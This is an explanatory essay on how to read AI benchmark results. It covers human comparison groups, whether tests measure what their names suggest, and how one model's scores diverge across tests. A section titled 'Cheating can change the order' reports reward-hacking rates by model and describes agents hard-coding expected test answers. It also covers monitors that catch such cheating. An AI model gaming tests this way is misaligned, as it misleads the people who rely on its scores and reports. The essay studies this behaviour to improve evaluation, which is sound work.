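Whether a model has reached "human level" on a test depends on which people it is compared with. On MMLU, GPT-3 outscored crowd workers but got less than half the estimated expert score. By the crowd-worker standard, it had already passed human level on professional examinations, though it was close to useless for professional work.

A domain expert is much harder to match, but only within the expert's own field. On GPQA, a model scoring halfway between the experts and the skilled people from other fields would beat a chemist on the physics questions but lose to a physicist. The expert scores for Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU each describe a group of specialists rather than one person.

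METR's paid contractors are a good stand-in for a capable newcomer, but they were many times slower than the maintainers who already knew the software. The contractors' times are relevant to a company hiring a freelancer for an unfamiliar project, while the maintainers' times are more relevant to whether an agent could replace the person who has maintained the company's payment system for six years.

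*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers report how many people took a test, who they were and how they were recruited. Developers should also report any differences between these people's test conditions and the model's. If there is no human comparison, developers should explain why and offer another point of reference.

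These rules would be just as useful for software tests. A report that gave only the human score would leave out the pay scheme that rewarded METR's contractors for giving up early, or the hundreds of chips used to produce NVIDIA's olympiad result.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Two benchmarks can both be described as tests of reasoning and still test different abilities. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only about a third compared models with people.

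Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, which makes many published rankings hard to trust. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two neighbouring entries in the top thirty.

The choice of tasks can also limit what a result shows. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a high score doesn't show that a model could solve the same problems with awkward numbers.

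The review covers papers published up to 2024, and only about 6% of the benchmarks in it tested code generation. It is good evidence of how researchers designed benchmarks then, but it can't show whether newer tests such as MirrorCode have the same faults.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If knowledge and reasoning tests measured separate abilities, two reasoning tests should produce more similar rankings than a reasoning test and a knowledge test, but often they did not. In some cases, sharing a format, such as multiple choice, mattered more than sharing a subject.

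This means that leading on a "reasoning" benchmark may add little to what a "knowledge" benchmark had already shown. It does not prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability, because the models ranged from tiny to very large, and a large model usually beats a tiny one on both. The study left out tasks with more than one exchange, so its results don't directly apply to agents.

### Cheating can change the order

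Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that includes tests of reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large could reverse a ranking. Suppose model A can solve 60% of a benchmark without cheating, and model B can solve 50%. When they get the chance to cheat, A does so at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate and B at Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Nadgir and colleagues found shortcuts in 20 of the 45 tasks in the hard version of CORE-Bench. If the same share of each model's unsolved tasks has a shortcut, and the grader misses all the cheating, A's score rises by about 0.1 points and B's by about 14, which puts B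 ahead, 64% to 60%.

Cheating at Claude Fable 5.2's rate would add less than one point in the same example. It is therefore unlikely to explain a big lead of one OpenAI or Anthropic model over another, but it could change which of two models ranks higher when their scores are a fraction of a point apart.

The calculation probably exaggerates the effect on a well-run benchmark, because reviewers catch some of the cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected test answers into the program. A language model that read the agents' work was very good at spotting clear cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection only a little. However, AISI treats the cheating rates from its own automatic monitor as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases.

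Cheating rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, the lowest of any model, while the next lowest was 39%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that four OpenAI models ranked ahead of Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's tracker. The two organisations used different scenarios and may have tested different OpenAI models. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so changing the prompt could move a model up or down either list.

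### One model, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has results on enough of these tests to show how far apart they can be:

| Test | Result | Human comparison | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | Problems take experts hours or days | Beyond most experts |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | About 70% for people with PhDs | Beyond expert |
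| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | About 90% for experts in their own fields | Below expert |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 63.7% | Tasks by working engineers, no human score | Often capable of mid-level work |
| Remote Labor Index | 20.8% | The professional's own delivery | Below professional on four jobs in five |
| Epoch's own work | 65% of rubric items | Standard for employees | Below employee standard |

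The two mathematics and science results at the top come from questions with one correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam also uses such questions, but the score there is lower, partly because of how its makers selected them.

Calling the tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE "mid-level" is a judgement, as no company has matched them to its job levels. Each task specifies a problem and leaves the solution open, much like the mid-level projects in Dropbox's career ladder. The score also includes partial credit, so 64% does not mean GPT-6 Astra would finish 64% of a mid-level engineer's work.

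Single results for this model can also mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the model reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9%, but the test's organisers measured 63%. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, the model's score fell from 100% to 39% when the test excluded historical vulnerabilities. Much of the perfect score may therefore have depended on flaws that were already publicly known.

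The results at the bottom of the table come from work in which the model has to judge what someone else needs. On FrontierMath, a mathematician states each problem exactly, and a program rejects wrong answers. In its pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra had to judge for itself whether its results made sense, and it judged incorrectly.
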